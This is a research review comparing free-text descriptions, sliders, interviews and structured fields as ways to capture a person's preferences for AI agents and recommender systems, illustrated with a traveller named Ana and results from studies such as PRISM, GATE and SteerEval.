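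Two checks suggest that the association reflects more than a general liking for good models, which was a possible explanation because models that people consider creative tend to be ones they also consider helpful. The association disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each slider with the wrong attribute, and a smaller one of 0.29 remained when they removed the quality common to all seven attributes. Still, the perceived measure averages over many people's judgments, and this alone may make it less noisy than a word count. The safest conclusion is that the sliders contain information about broad impressions of a model, and that "no insight" is too strong a reading of the 0.09.

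Participants' written feedback helped predict how much weight they gave length in their ratings. Those who had asked for shorter replies in other conversations gave it less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities on the sliders didn't detectably improve the predictions. Their absolute answers did, mainly because people who cared more about an AI sharing their values rewarded length less, which the researchers hadn't expected.

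The written feedback and the sliders differed in content and timing as well as format, so this result doesn't establish that text works better than sliders. No slider asked about length, and people used the sliders before seeing any replies but gave feedback just after seeing some. A slider labelled "shorter or longer replies", offered after a few conversations, might have done just as well. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would ask for the same preferences in both abstract and concrete terms before people rate anything.

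The rules that picked requests out of the feedback also missed most of them. A human coder checked a sample and estimated that the rules caught 22% of requests for shorter replies and 18% of requests for longer ones. They typically missed indirect requests, such as a wish for more examples. About a quarter of their flags were wrong. A more accurate way of identifying requests might show a stronger link, although such errors don't always make a link look weaker.

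None of this helped much in predicting held-out choices. A model that treated everyone alike ranked 65.8% of pairs of replies in the same order as the person did. Adding that person's written feedback from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points. Sliders gave no detectable improvement in any of the four ways the researchers used them. A better model of the average person, with no personal information, raised the baseline by 1.11 points. PRISM-X, which went back to 530 of the participants two years later, also found only marginal gains from training on individuals' own preferences.

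People differed in lasting ways, especially in how much they favored longer replies. But the median person had six conversations, and weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations hardly correlated with those from the other half. The replies were also short, with a median of 57 words, so someone who preferred a longer reply in 2023 may not want a long one from a current assistant. The 0.13 therefore applies to brief histories and these particular ways of using them, and isn't an upper limit on what Ana could tell an agent.

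Free text can also cover matters that ratings seldom reveal. Bell and colleagues compared PRISM's statements about how an AI should behave with the reasons people in another dataset gave for preferring particular replies. Safety, fairness and tone came up much more often in the statements. The suggested explanation is that current models rarely say anything vile, so people rarely have reason to mark them down for it. This is plausible, although the two groups were different people doing different tasks.

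### Letting a language model ask

Everyone who took PRISM's survey got the same questions. A language model can instead choose each question based on the previous answer, and can ask about cases the person hasn't considered. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) calls this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The researchers recruited 388 people for three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept.

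GPT-4 questioned some of the participants for up to five minutes. Depending on the group, it asked open questions, yes-or-no questions or invented examples for people to judge. Other participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences, like Ana's. GPT-4 then read the transcript or the paragraph and predicted the person's answers to new cases. Its score for each case was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

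Questioning people worked better than having them write a paragraph in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better on every task, though the bread task had too few participants for the difference to be reliable. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

On the email task, predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. The difference may be noise, but one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". The written rule was narrower than the person's judgment, and an example would have shown this.

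GATE changed several things at once: the model chose the topics, people responded in small steps, and the predictor saw the questions as well as the answers. The yes-or-no questions were also more open than a checkbox, because people could type any answer. One person, asked whether it is ethical to steal bread for a starving child, wrote, "Yes bc its to help a child in need". This reply gives both a yes-or-no answer and a free-text reason, as a short hybrid profile would.

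Later work has tried to make the questioning more systematic. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a complete user profile, generate questions that it answers, and remove those answers one at a time. They then train a model to reverse the process by asking questions until it has rebuilt the profile. The model gets better at "funnel" questions, which start broad and become specific. However, it learns to recover what existing profiles contain, which doesn't help it find preferences that none of them include.

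One of the interviewers in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) combines the formats. Its instructions are to offer levels such as "brief/moderate/detailed", then record each preference as a value from 1 to 5, along with what the user said to indicate it. If the user has no strong preference, it leaves the item out. PRISM's sliders gave people no such way to distinguish indifference from a considered middle position.

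Adaptive questions don't reliably produce better predictions. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used interviews to build models of individual consumers. The AI-led interviews gave richer material than a fixed set of questions, but the researchers found no evidence that the resulting models were better at predicting people's ratings or rankings of marketing claims.

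In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each, then asked the adults to respond to 25 moral and social dilemmas. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of the answers correctly with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer scored 40.7%. Twenty-six participants also answered four follow-up questions that were the same for everyone, and these worked about as well as the adaptive ones.

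A second model then checked the transcripts behind 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of the cases, it found nothing that pointed to the person's answer over the alternatives. People had talked about their fears, values and ways of coping, which were relevant to the dilemmas but didn't determine their answers. Of all 782 pairings of a person with a multiple-choice dilemma, only nine had a transcript with an explicit statement about that kind of situation. The same interviews did help GPT-5 guess people's personality type. Such an interview might show that Ana is devoted to her father, but an agent still wouldn't know from that whether to book the 18:30 on a Friday.

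The study was small, and responses to dilemmas are harder to predict than choices of train tickets. Its results rule out a gain of more than about three points from the interview, but not a smaller one. They also seem inconsistent with GATE, where five minutes of questions did help. A likely reason is that GPT-4 in GATE asked about the topic it would later make predictions about, such as stealing bread, while the hour-long interview covered ten general areas of psychology. Casual conversation is even less directed. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which, and 75% thought the one from a questionnaire represented them better than the one a language model had inferred from their chats. The model was at a disadvantage because some values never came up in the chats.

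An interviewer may also change the person it is interviewing. Li and colleagues checked for this and found that people interviewed by GPT-4 judged the test cases much as people who had written a paragraph did. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking through a personal dilemma with a language model temporarily shifts people's priorities towards personal concerns, even though the model was told not to recommend anything. Judgments about email addresses are probably harder to shift than the priorities of someone thinking about a job or a family problem. If Ana's agent asks about her values while she is discussing a problem like that, it should ask again another day.

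### Choosing a question, a slider or a blank box

The blank box should come first, because once Ana has seen a list she can't give an unprompted answer. Yeager's results are a reason to ask her more than one open question, with different scopes, such as what she likes about a good trip and what an agent could book that would upset her. She is more likely to mention the Friday dinner in answer to the second. A list can then catch what she forgot, and the agent should record which items she volunteered and which she only ticked.

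Sliders suit broad qualities, provided the agent knows how people perceive the options. Ana's 4 out of 5 for ethics is probably useful, if at all, only alongside other travellers' opinions of how each operator treats people. Using an emissions figure to measure ethics would repeat the mistake of counting capitalised words to measure factuality. This extrapolates from chatbots to trains, but the alternative is to invent a conversion for her score with no evidence behind it. The form should directly name concrete matters, such as the number of changes or hours on the train, and whether she then answers with a slider or a sentence may matter less.

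Questions about limits and exceptions should use cases close to the decisions the agent will face. To find out whether Ana's 150 includes the extra for decent treatment, the agent could ask, "The only operator that treats its staff well costs 160. Should I book it?" and leave room for a comment after the yes or no. Another slider wouldn't settle this, and asking her to write more about ethics might not either. People differ in how much questioning they will put up with, and in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), reactions to it seemed to vary more from user to user than from task to task. But the booking question takes a few seconds to answer, and if Ana types "yes, unless work is paying", the agent also learns about a condition nobody had thought to put on the form.

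## Predicting the person's answers from text and from fields

Once Ana has described herself, a tester can check whether a model predicts her answers from the description. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this for 1,052 US adults, with five descriptions of each. The team redid the analysis in November 2026 with a newer language model. After the team had designed the study and collected the data, three of its members founded a company that develops such simulations.

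### Five descriptions of the same people

Participants first talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interview had 99 scripted questions about their life story, work, health, money and politics, and the AI added 82 follow-up questions on average. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as religion, family and public spending. They also took a 44-item personality test, played five games for real money, and wrote a short paragraph about themselves. Two weeks later they repeated the questionnaires and games so that the researchers could measure how consistently each person responded.

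Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, predicted each person's first set of survey answers from five descriptions, one at a time. The first and simplest contained five demographic facts: age, gender, race, political ideology and party. The second was the person's own paragraph, the third was their answers to the other survey and personality questions, and the fourth was the interview transcript. The fifth was a hybrid profile that combined the transcript with the survey and personality answers.

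To keep the model from seeing the answers it had to predict, Park and colleagues removed each question from the survey input before the model predicted its answer. They also dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions from the scoring because the interviewer had asked almost the same thing. With those 27 included, the predictions from the interview would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

The table gives results for Opus 5.5 and, from an earlier analysis, OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Demographics scored 60.4, which is 19.1 points below the test-retest agreement of 79.5. The interview scored 9.0 points higher than demographics, so it closed 47% of that gap (9.0 / 19.1).

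| Description | Correct, Opus 5.5 | Share of gap closed | Correct, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0% | 56.2% |
| Own paragraph | 59.7% | −4% | 56.2% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 47% | 64.9% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 47% | 65.6% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 65% | 68.3% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | |

Picking the most common answer to each question, with no information about the person, would have been right 59.3% of the time, so the demographics and the paragraph added almost nothing to accuracy.

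The 79.5% is a benchmark that a model can exceed. Suppose people have a usual answer to a yes-or-no question and give it 88% of the time. If they answer the question twice, their answers will agree about 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), but a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 88% of the time. Measured against 88%, the hybrid profile closed only 45% of the gap.

### Why the paragraph did so badly

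The paragraph was the only description that people wrote themselves, and its low score may reflect the instructions more than a weakness of free text. People were asked to describe themselves as they might to a stranger, including their background, personality and demographics. In one example, a 20-year-old from New York mentions sports, nature, restaurants, kind friends and a younger sister. A model can infer little from this about the person's views on gun permits or school prayer, the kind of topic the survey covers. The demographic description, by contrast, always included ideology and party. Sorensen and colleagues found something similar when demographic details predicted opinions better than value profiles did.

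People weren't told to write about what they valued or what they would want someone to do on their behalf, so the result is weak evidence about a paragraph like Ana's, which covers the decisions her agent will make. Even for personality, which the instructions did mention, predictions from the study's paragraphs were barely better than predictions from demographics. They had a correlation of 0.75 with people's test scores, compared with 0.73 for demographics, 0.82 for survey answers and 0.83 for the interview.

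The paragraph also pushed the model's answers towards stereotypes. Park and colleagues compared the answers the model gave from the paragraph with the person's real answers and with those it gave from demographics alone. The paragraph-based answers matched the demographic ones more often than the person's, by 15.6 percentage points. When the model had the interview and survey answers, its answers matched the person's more often than the demographic ones, by 3.6 points. The paragraph probably led to stereotyping because the model fills gaps in a short text with assumptions about similar people. If Ana introduced herself as a 45-year-old mother, the model might suggest holidays based on a stereotype of 45-year-old mothers.

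The gap in accuracy between the political groups that the model predicted best and worst was 10.3 points with the paragraph, 7.9 with demographics and 5.2 with the hybrid profile. These groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they repeated their own answers.

### Interviews and survey answers

The interview and the survey answers contained different information, so their nearly equal scores don't show that format makes no difference. For 200 participants, Opus 5.5 looked for the answer to each survey question in the transcript. It judged that people had stated the answer in 10.5% of cases, and had stated or implied it in 41.4%. For survey answers, the figures were 5.5% and 54.8%.

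The transcripts covered about 70% of the questions on facts and behaviour but only about a quarter of those on political, social and moral attitudes, so the interview did better on work, religion and well-being, and the survey answers did better on attitudes. The near-tie between the two depends on how many questions of each kind the survey contains. The hybrid profile led by more than three points because it contained more information than either of its parts.

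The survey answers had an advantage because they resembled the answers the model had to predict. When it predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, for example, its input included what they had said about sex between teenagers of 14 to 16. The survey answers were also quicker to collect. The median participant spent 55 minutes on all the questionnaires, less than half the length of the interview.

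Predictions based on the interview held up slightly better over time. When Park and colleagues scored the predictions against the answers people gave two weeks later, the survey-based predictions fell from 69.3% to 67.7% and the interview-based ones only from 69.4% to 68.5%. The 0.85-point difference is small but too consistent to be chance. People had filled in the survey input in the same sitting as the original answers to be predicted, so both probably reflected the same mood and reading of the questions. The two-week comparison is more relevant for Ana because an agent always acts after the description it uses was written.

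The choice of model mattered more than the choice between these two descriptions. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 raised every row of the table by 3.5 to 4.5 points, even though GPT-4o also had notes on each person written from the perspective of different social sciences.

Conventional software can also predict answers from fields more accurately than a language model. Park and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that combines many small yes-or-no rules, on other participants' answers to the questions being predicted. Given a new person's demographics and remaining survey answers, the trees scored 72.6%, compared with 69.3% for Opus 5.5 reading the survey answers without such training. A fixed schema makes this possible because everyone has answered the same questions, so software can learn which answers tend to go together, though it can't do this for a question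 that nobody has answered before.

Training on other participants also helped a language model that read text. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, scored 69.0% with the interviews and survey answers before this training and 75.2% after it. With demographics alone, the trained model reached only 62.2%, so the training was of little use when the description contained so little about the person.

### Shorter and plainer transcripts

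In the first of two exploratory tests that changed the transcript, a language model rewrote each interview as bullet points that kept the facts but removed the person's way of speaking. Accuracy fell from 69.4% to 68.7%, so the bullet points kept 8.3 of the 9.0 percentage points that the interview had gained over demographics, or 92%.

This comparison is close to a test of format alone, since the interview and the task stayed the same. It suggests that the model gained little from people's own phrasing. But bullet points are still text, and unlike a schema they could include whatever the person had brought up. The loss of 0.7 points may also come from facts the summary omitted rather than from the change in phrasing.

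The second test removed a random 80% of each transcript, which left about 1,300 words. Accuracy was 67.1%, so a fifth of the interview kept about three-quarters of its advantage. A 24-minute interview might not do as well, because it would have to skip topics or rush through them, while random cuts leave fragments from many parts of a two-hour conversation.

Much of the interview's contribution was fairly mundane. One participant had been on disability benefits for about 17 years, so the model could infer that this person had no supervisor at work. Another distrusted banks and used credit unions, which answered a question about confidence in banks. But the interview also beat demographics by about 5 points on questions whose answers people had neither stated nor clearly implied, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

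Su and colleagues found no benefit from an hour-long interview, probably because it almost never touched on the dilemmas for which the model had to predict answers. Here, the interviewer and the survey covered many of the same parts of life. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth doing if the task was to predict exercise.

In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) varied the relevance of the information while keeping the format the same. They had a language model write free-text profiles from people's film reviews, shopping records or survey answers, then used the profiles to predict how groups such as Democrats or people aged 30 to 49 would answer a survey. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the real one.

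On the General Social Survey, this error was 0.169 with profiles based on film reviews, the same as with no information about the group. Naming a single attribute, such as the group's age range, reduced it to 0.151. Profiles based on answers to the same survey predicted answers to its remaining questions better, and improved with more answers. The film-review profiles did poorly partly because the software had to guess which group each reviewer belonged to. When Lee and colleagues assigned profiles to the right groups, the predictions improved substantially.

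### Choices with money at stake

In one respect the games are a closer test than the survey, because Ana's agent will spend her money. In one game, participants received $5 and decided how much to give to a stranger. In the others, they could trust someone with money, return some of what they had received, contribute to a common fund, or cooperate with a partner who might not. The researchers converted every choice to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the predictions were from the real choices.

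None of the descriptions predicted people's choices much better than assuming everyone would make the average choice, which gave an average error of 0.28. The error was 0.27 with demographics or the paragraph, 0.28 with the interview, and 0.29 with survey answers or the hybrid profile. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. When dividing the $5, the model was off by about 95 cents whether it had read five facts about the person or a two-hour interview.

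One reason is that the interviews hardly covered this kind of decision. Opus 5.5 found no statement of how the person would play in any transcript it checked, and found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. The model also predicted that people would pursue their own earnings more than they did, and the richer descriptions didn't correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. They propose adding questions about how people would divide money between themselves and someone else.

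The result is a reason not to expect a longer account of Ana's values to be enough to show how much she will actually pay for decent treatment, though buying a train ticket isn't much like a one-off game with a stranger. The question about the operator at 160 at least makes her consider the trade-off.

### Fields made from biographies

In Park's study, the text and the fields contained different facts. Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Role of Context Representations in the Behavioral Fidelity*, avoided this by deriving the fields from the text. They used data on 39,315 people who had rated and reviewed recipes, averaging fewer than three reviews each.

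A language model read each person's biography and filled in two questionnaires on their behalf. One covered attitudes to food, such as the importance of price, convenience and familiarity, and the other covered dietary restrictions and health goals. Five open-weight models then used the biography, the completed questionnaires, or both to predict the person's ratings and write reviews in their place.

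With all five models, the biography alone gave the smallest errors in predicted ratings. The questionnaires gave larger errors, but the reviews written from them were more like the real ones. Balloccu and colleagues conclude that the combination was the most faithful overall because it had the strengths of both, but this conclusion depends on counting the reviews. An agent choosing a recipe needs to predict how much the person will like it, and the biography alone was best for that.

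The model filled in the questionnaires from the biography alone, so they could omit or misstate facts about the person but not add any. If a biography mentions only that its author cooks for three boys, the model has to answer "unknown" to the question about price or guess. The models also varied in how reliably their answers fitted the schema, and they had the most trouble with the questionnaire on diet and health. The biography's advantage on ratings may therefore come from mistakes in the conversion rather than from any strength of prose.

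People filling in the questionnaires themselves could have supplied facts missing from their biographies, such as a nut allergy, and would have shown how they use a rating scale. Their use of the scale seems to have mattered in Park's personality test. Predictions from the interview and from the survey answers were about equally good at identifying which traits were strong or weak in a person, but those from the survey answers were closer to the actual scores, with an average error of 0.49 rather than 0.57 on a five-point scale. So the finding that text better conveys how strongly people feel may not apply when they fill in the fields themselves.

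The improvement in the reviews is harder to explain, because the questionnaires contained nothing that wasn't already in the text. Perhaps they spelled out attitudes the models would otherwise have overlooked. A line about convenience might prompt a remark about preparation time, which real reviewers also tend to mention. If so, fields can help a model use what the text already contains, at least when it is writing.

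### When a profile made the replies less popular

A good prediction is only useful if the agent then does something the person likes. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by bringing back 530 participants from the PRISM study two years later. Each person talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model from Meta. Another had a profile of the participant in its instructions. The other two were further trained on PRISM ratings, one on everyone's ratings together and one with an adjustment for each individual.

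Some participants' profiles contained only demographics. The others also included a summary that GPT-4o wrote from the participant's statement of how an AI should behave and from their earlier conversations and ratings. The statements were two years old, but most participants still agreed with theirs.

After seeing one reply from each model, people chose the profiled model 17.7% of the time, the ordinary one 22.0%, and the two trained models 28.5% and 31.8%. About four people chose the profiled model for every five who chose the ordinary one (odds ratio 0.80).

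Shorter replies explain most of why people chose the profiled model less often. Its first reply averaged 262 characters and the ordinary model's 306. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57, so a shortfall of 44 characters would be expected to multiply the odds by about 0.82 (1.57 to the power of −0.44), which is nearly the whole effect. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the odds ratio rose to 0.98. In the ratings people gave after longer conversations, the adjustment left a small penalty of 2.0 points out of 100, down from 3.6.

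Even with the adjustment, the profile may be partly responsible for the lost votes, because it may have made the replies shorter. If a participant had once asked for concise answers, a model that followed the request would have lost votes to one that hadn't received it. The description would then be partly at fault, because it recorded a preference that didn't match the participant's choices.

The comparison changed the model as well as the profile. The ordinary Llama had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model does. Participants were randomly assigned to a profiled model with either 8 or 70 billion, and they rated the larger one 6.0 points lower. If the two groups were about equal in size, the average penalty of 3.6 points works out to roughly 0.6 for the smaller model and 6.6 for the larger. The profile may therefore have made almost no difference to the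 ratings when both models had 8 billion parameters. It is unclear why the larger model did worse, and the experiment did not test it without a profile.

The experiment found no clear difference between giving a model a summary of someone's preferences and giving it only their demographics. The odds of choosing a model with only demographics were 1.07 times the odds of choosing one with the summary (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.36), so a moderate difference in either direction remains possible. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small models and hadn't optimised the instructions, and that profiles probably work better with leading models. Both Llama models were well behind the best available in 2025, and the improvement from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 in Park's study shows how much a stronger model can help.

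The same project also tested whether GPT-4o could pick a person's favourite from four conversations they had held. The model read the conversations along with the person's demographics, their statements about AI behaviour and their own description of their values. Of these tests, this is the closest to using a paragraph like Ana's. GPT-4o was right 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings, given in the same session, agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time.

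It isn't clear how much the descriptions contributed to the 40.1%, because GPT-4o didn't also make the predictions without them. It might have done nearly as well by favouring long, specific replies, which most people liked. It also tended to favour the first conversation it read, ranking it best 33.8% of the time and the last only 15.0%, although the order was random and people slightly favoured the last.

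### How much format matters

None of these studies gave the same reader the same facts both as free text and as fields the person had filled in. The bullet points and the recipe questionnaires come closest, but in both, a model converted text into something more structured. Such a test can show what the conversion loses, but not what people would put in a form and leave out of a paragraph, such as Ana's limit of 150.

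Format alone probably has little effect when a capable language model reads the description. Rewriting the interviews lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while using a better model raised it by about four and adding relevant information raised it by nine to twelve. These figures are for opinion surveys, and a schema that forces people to choose between unsuitable answers could lower accuracy much more than bullet points do. But conventional software can get more out of fields than an untrained language model does if it has enough other people's answers.

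If Ana's agent runs on a good language model, rewriting her four fields as sentences would help her much less than adding the information missing from either description.

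## Letting the person read and correct a profile: evidence from recommender systems

Showing a description to the person it describes is one way to find out what it leaves out. Designers of recommender systems, the software that suggests films, songs and products, have been working on this for several years.

### From vectors to readable profiles

A recommender starts from what its customers have rated, played or skipped. The classic method, collaborative filtering, suggests what people with similar records liked. Some systems also use tags, such as "heist" or "slow-paced", and score how much each customer likes each one. Others compress a person's record into a vector, and every film or song into another. In the simplest version, the software predicts how much the person will like a film by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

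score = Σ *p*ⱼ *q*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼ is the *j*th number in the person's vector and *q*ⱼ is the *j*th number in the film's. This is much like the weighted formula for Ana's tickets, except that the software created the attributes and none has a name. Spotify's vectors contain 120 numbers, and a listener who is tired of getting lullabies can't tell which to change.

*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the vector with a short text. Software summarises a person's tastes from their ratings or viewing history, unless the person prefers to write the summary, and a recommender then ranks films using only that summary. The summary has to be short enough for people to check, but a shorter one leaves more out.

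The person has control because the recommender uses only the summary. If it also used the viewing history, someone could delete "likes war films" and still be recommended war films.

In an invented example, a person gives low ratings to *The Hangover*, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Memento*. The software summarises their dislikes as romantic comedies, films about the Second World War and complicated films. The person rewrites the summary to say that they dislike drunken behaviour and young people's antics, but are fine with more refined romantic comedies, and with violence if the cinematography is as good as Tarantino's. The suggestions then change from films like *The Waterboy* and *Felon* to films like *Roman Holiday* and *No Country for Old Men*.

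Most of these corrections are reasons and exceptions, which the ratings alone couldn't have shown. An earlier system that Balog helped build could express some exceptions in sentences of the form "You don't like X unless Y", where X and Y were tags. But people could only delete parts of these sentences, so someone like Ana couldn't have added a mention of her son.

Radlinski and colleagues also hoped that people would keep one summary and share it with several services. A vector can't be shared this way because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it is tied to the model that produced it.

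### A paragraph compared with five films

A year later, several of the same researchers tested whether a recommender could work from people's own words. For *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (Sanner, Balog and colleagues, 2023), 153 paid contractors wrote a short paragraph about the films they liked and another about those they disliked. They then named five films of each kind, and later rated 40 films, including many they hadn't seen.

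Two of the recommenders compared had picked 20 of these 40 films, which might have given them an advantage, so the fairest test is the other 20, which the researchers drew at random. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives most credit for putting a person's favourites near the top. The researchers also gave PaLM, a Google language model, examples from three other people.

| Information about the person | Method | Score |
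|---|---|---|
| None | Random order | 0.532 |
| None | Most popular films first | 0.624 |
| Liked films | Best conventional recommender | 0.644 |
| Liked films | PaLM | 0.636 |
| Paragraph about likes | PaLM | 0.650 |
| Both | PaLM | 0.640 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 0.03, so the paragraph did about as well as the films, and combining the two worked no better than either alone. None of them clearly beat a list of the most popular films. The paragraph was quicker to provide, though. People took a median of 67 seconds to describe what they liked, compared with 174 seconds to name five films they liked. They also wrote a second paragraph after naming the films, but it took longer than the first and worked no better.

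Text probably did well because these recommenders had no viewing history. With only five films, collaborative filtering has little to match against other people's records, but "I like comedies" covers thousands of films, and PaLM had already learned in training which films are comedies. The paragraphs didn't have to be good, either. One explains what fantasy films are and hardly mentions its writer.

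Adding dislikes made no meaningful difference, though this is uncertain for written dislikes. The published scores with and without them are identical to three decimal places on all four sets of films, which looks like a copying mistake. With dislikes alone, PaLM did no better than the popularity list.

### Text alongside a listening history

PaLM is now several generations out of date, and most customers of a streaming service have a usage history. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes text profiles that Spotify has deployed to millions of listeners. A language model writes each profile from data about what the person plays, follows and hides, under four headings: music, podcasts, audiobooks and listening rhythms.

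To test the profiles, the researchers trained the same ranking model on text, on Spotify's usual vectors, and on both. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right track comes first, ½ when it comes second, ⅓ for third, and so on. Text scored 0.937, vectors 0.956 and the combination 0.962. Only about 30% of users got better predictions from the combination than from vectors alone. In search, text improved the ranking of results by 0.9%, vectors by 1.7% and the combination by 2.2%.

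In another test, a language model had to pick, from a list of five tracks, one that the person later played. It scored 0.656 with no profile, 0.776 with the person's own profile and 0.477 with a random stranger's. Guessing would score about 0.46. The stranger's profile was much worse than none, presumably because the model relied on it instead of the information it had used without a profile. An agent with a badly wrong description of Ana might likewise do worse than one that booked the most popular train.

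*Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared three ways of representing preferences: a table of which items each person had interacted with, free-text profiles, and a small set of named features that a language model derived from the text. For people with little history, text predicted preferences much better than collaborative filtering, which uses the interaction table, and it remained competitive as their histories grew. The features kept most of the text's predictive value, and simple combinations of all three consistently did best.

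The result for the features resembles the small loss Park and colleagues found when they reduced interviews to bullet points. It suggests that fields can capture much of what makes a paragraph useful for prediction, but these fields came from the text rather than from a form designed in advance.

Like the recipe questionnaires, the features contained only information already in the text. Combining them can still help because models that read different versions can make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when a system averages the models' predictions. Fazelnia and colleagues give a similar explanation for Spotify's gain, since their text and vectors both come from listening behaviour. They expect the gain may shrink as the vectors improve.

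### Whether recommendations follow an edit

Correcting a profile is only worthwhile if the recommendations then change. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 94 topics: 19 film genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies". A language model wrote profiles from real users' viewing histories. Software then edited each profile, for example by adding that the user does not want to see mystery films. The recommender ranked the same 100 films, half of which fitted the topic, before and after the edit.

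The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen film on the topic ranks above a randomly chosen one that isn't. It is 1 if all the films on the topic come first, 0 if they all come last, and about 0.5 if the order is random. Requests for more of a topic raised it by 0.048 on average, and requests for less lowered it by 0.027. There are 2,500 pairs of one film on the topic and one that isn't, so the average request for less reversed the order of only about 67 pairs, net. The measure moved in the requested direction for 89 of the 94 topics when the edit asked for more, and for 76 when it asked for less.

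Requests about genres had more than three times the effect of requests about content warnings. The request not to see films where the dog dies lowered the measure by just 0.001. The recommender had only each film's title and a short description, which rarely mentions what happens to the dog. When Zhou and colleagues added a note to each film on whether the topic applied, the effect of asking for less grew from 0.027 to 0.168, and for content warnings it grew tenfold. Many of the failures therefore came from missing information about the films. Ana's agent would have the same problem with "people are treated decently" if it had only a timetable and a list of fares.

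Negative requests could also backfire. The results so far come from a language model that predicted a score for each film. A faster method converts the profile and the film descriptions into vectors, called embeddings, and picks the films whose vectors are most similar to the profile's. With this method, asking for less of a topic moved it up the ranking by 0.047. A profile containing "does not want to see horror" is more similar to a horror film's description than a profile that never mentions horror. Spotify's researchers found the same problem. Requests such as "more jazz" raised the share of matching tracks in the top 20 from 56% to 74%, but "no electronic music" produced more electronic music. If Ana's agent searched for hotels this way, "nowhere near a casino" might return hotels close to casinos.

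Zhou and colleagues also found that edits with stronger wording had a larger effect. Having a language model rewrite the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence at the end, perhaps because the rewrite removed statements that contradicted the request. At Spotify, adding the request to the existing profile worked better than regenerating the profile. The two systems ranked items differently, so the best kind of edit may depend on the system using the profile.

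An edit rarely disturbed a person's other preferences. The researchers checked how the film the person actually watched next ranked among the 50 films that matched it in being about the topic or not. On average, its rank changed by at most about three places. These results come from a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a current one would probably follow edits better. Software made the edits, so the results don't show whether people would have liked the new recommendations.

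### When an edit changes every score equally

In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) rebuilt an earlier recommender that predicts star ratings from text profiles. When they changed the preference in a profile from romantic comedies to crime and mystery thrillers, the predicted ratings for 330 films rose by 0.07 stars on average. Ratings rose by 0.09 for crime films and 0.06 for romances, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of crime films in the top 50 went from 28% to 30%.

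The system had learned something close to

predicted rating = *a* + *b*

where *a* depends on the profile and *b* on the film. Changing the profile changes *a*, which adds the same amount to every film and leaves their order as it was. A "son present" field would fail on Ana's form for the same reason.

Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training rather than the text. Every training example was a film the person had chosen to watch and review, so the training data included no mismatches between a person and a film. The system could predict these ratings by learning only how generously each person rated films and how good each film was.

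The usual accuracy tests did not reveal this problem. The system did about as well on them as conventional recommenders, but the tests only measured how well it ordered films the person had already chosen. When it had to find one such film among 99 others, it placed the film at the 54th percentile on average, or the 51st when it also had film descriptions. Guessing would give the 50th, and a conventional recommender trained to rank films reached the 81st.

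A general-purpose language model that reads Ana's paragraph hasn't had this training, so her agent may not have the same fault. But the example shows that good predictions of past choices don't prove that an agent is using the description. A tester should also change a sentence, such as the one about Ana's son, and check that the right bookings change and the others don't.

### Tags and sliders as controls

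The effect of changing a tag or slider is easier to predict. If a person excludes a tag, software can put every film with that tag at the bottom of the list. That would lower SteerEval's measure from about 0.5 to 0, compared with a change of 0.027 for a sentence, or 0.168 for a sentence and full information about the films. For a hard constraint such as Ana's Friday dinner, this is a strong argument for a filter.

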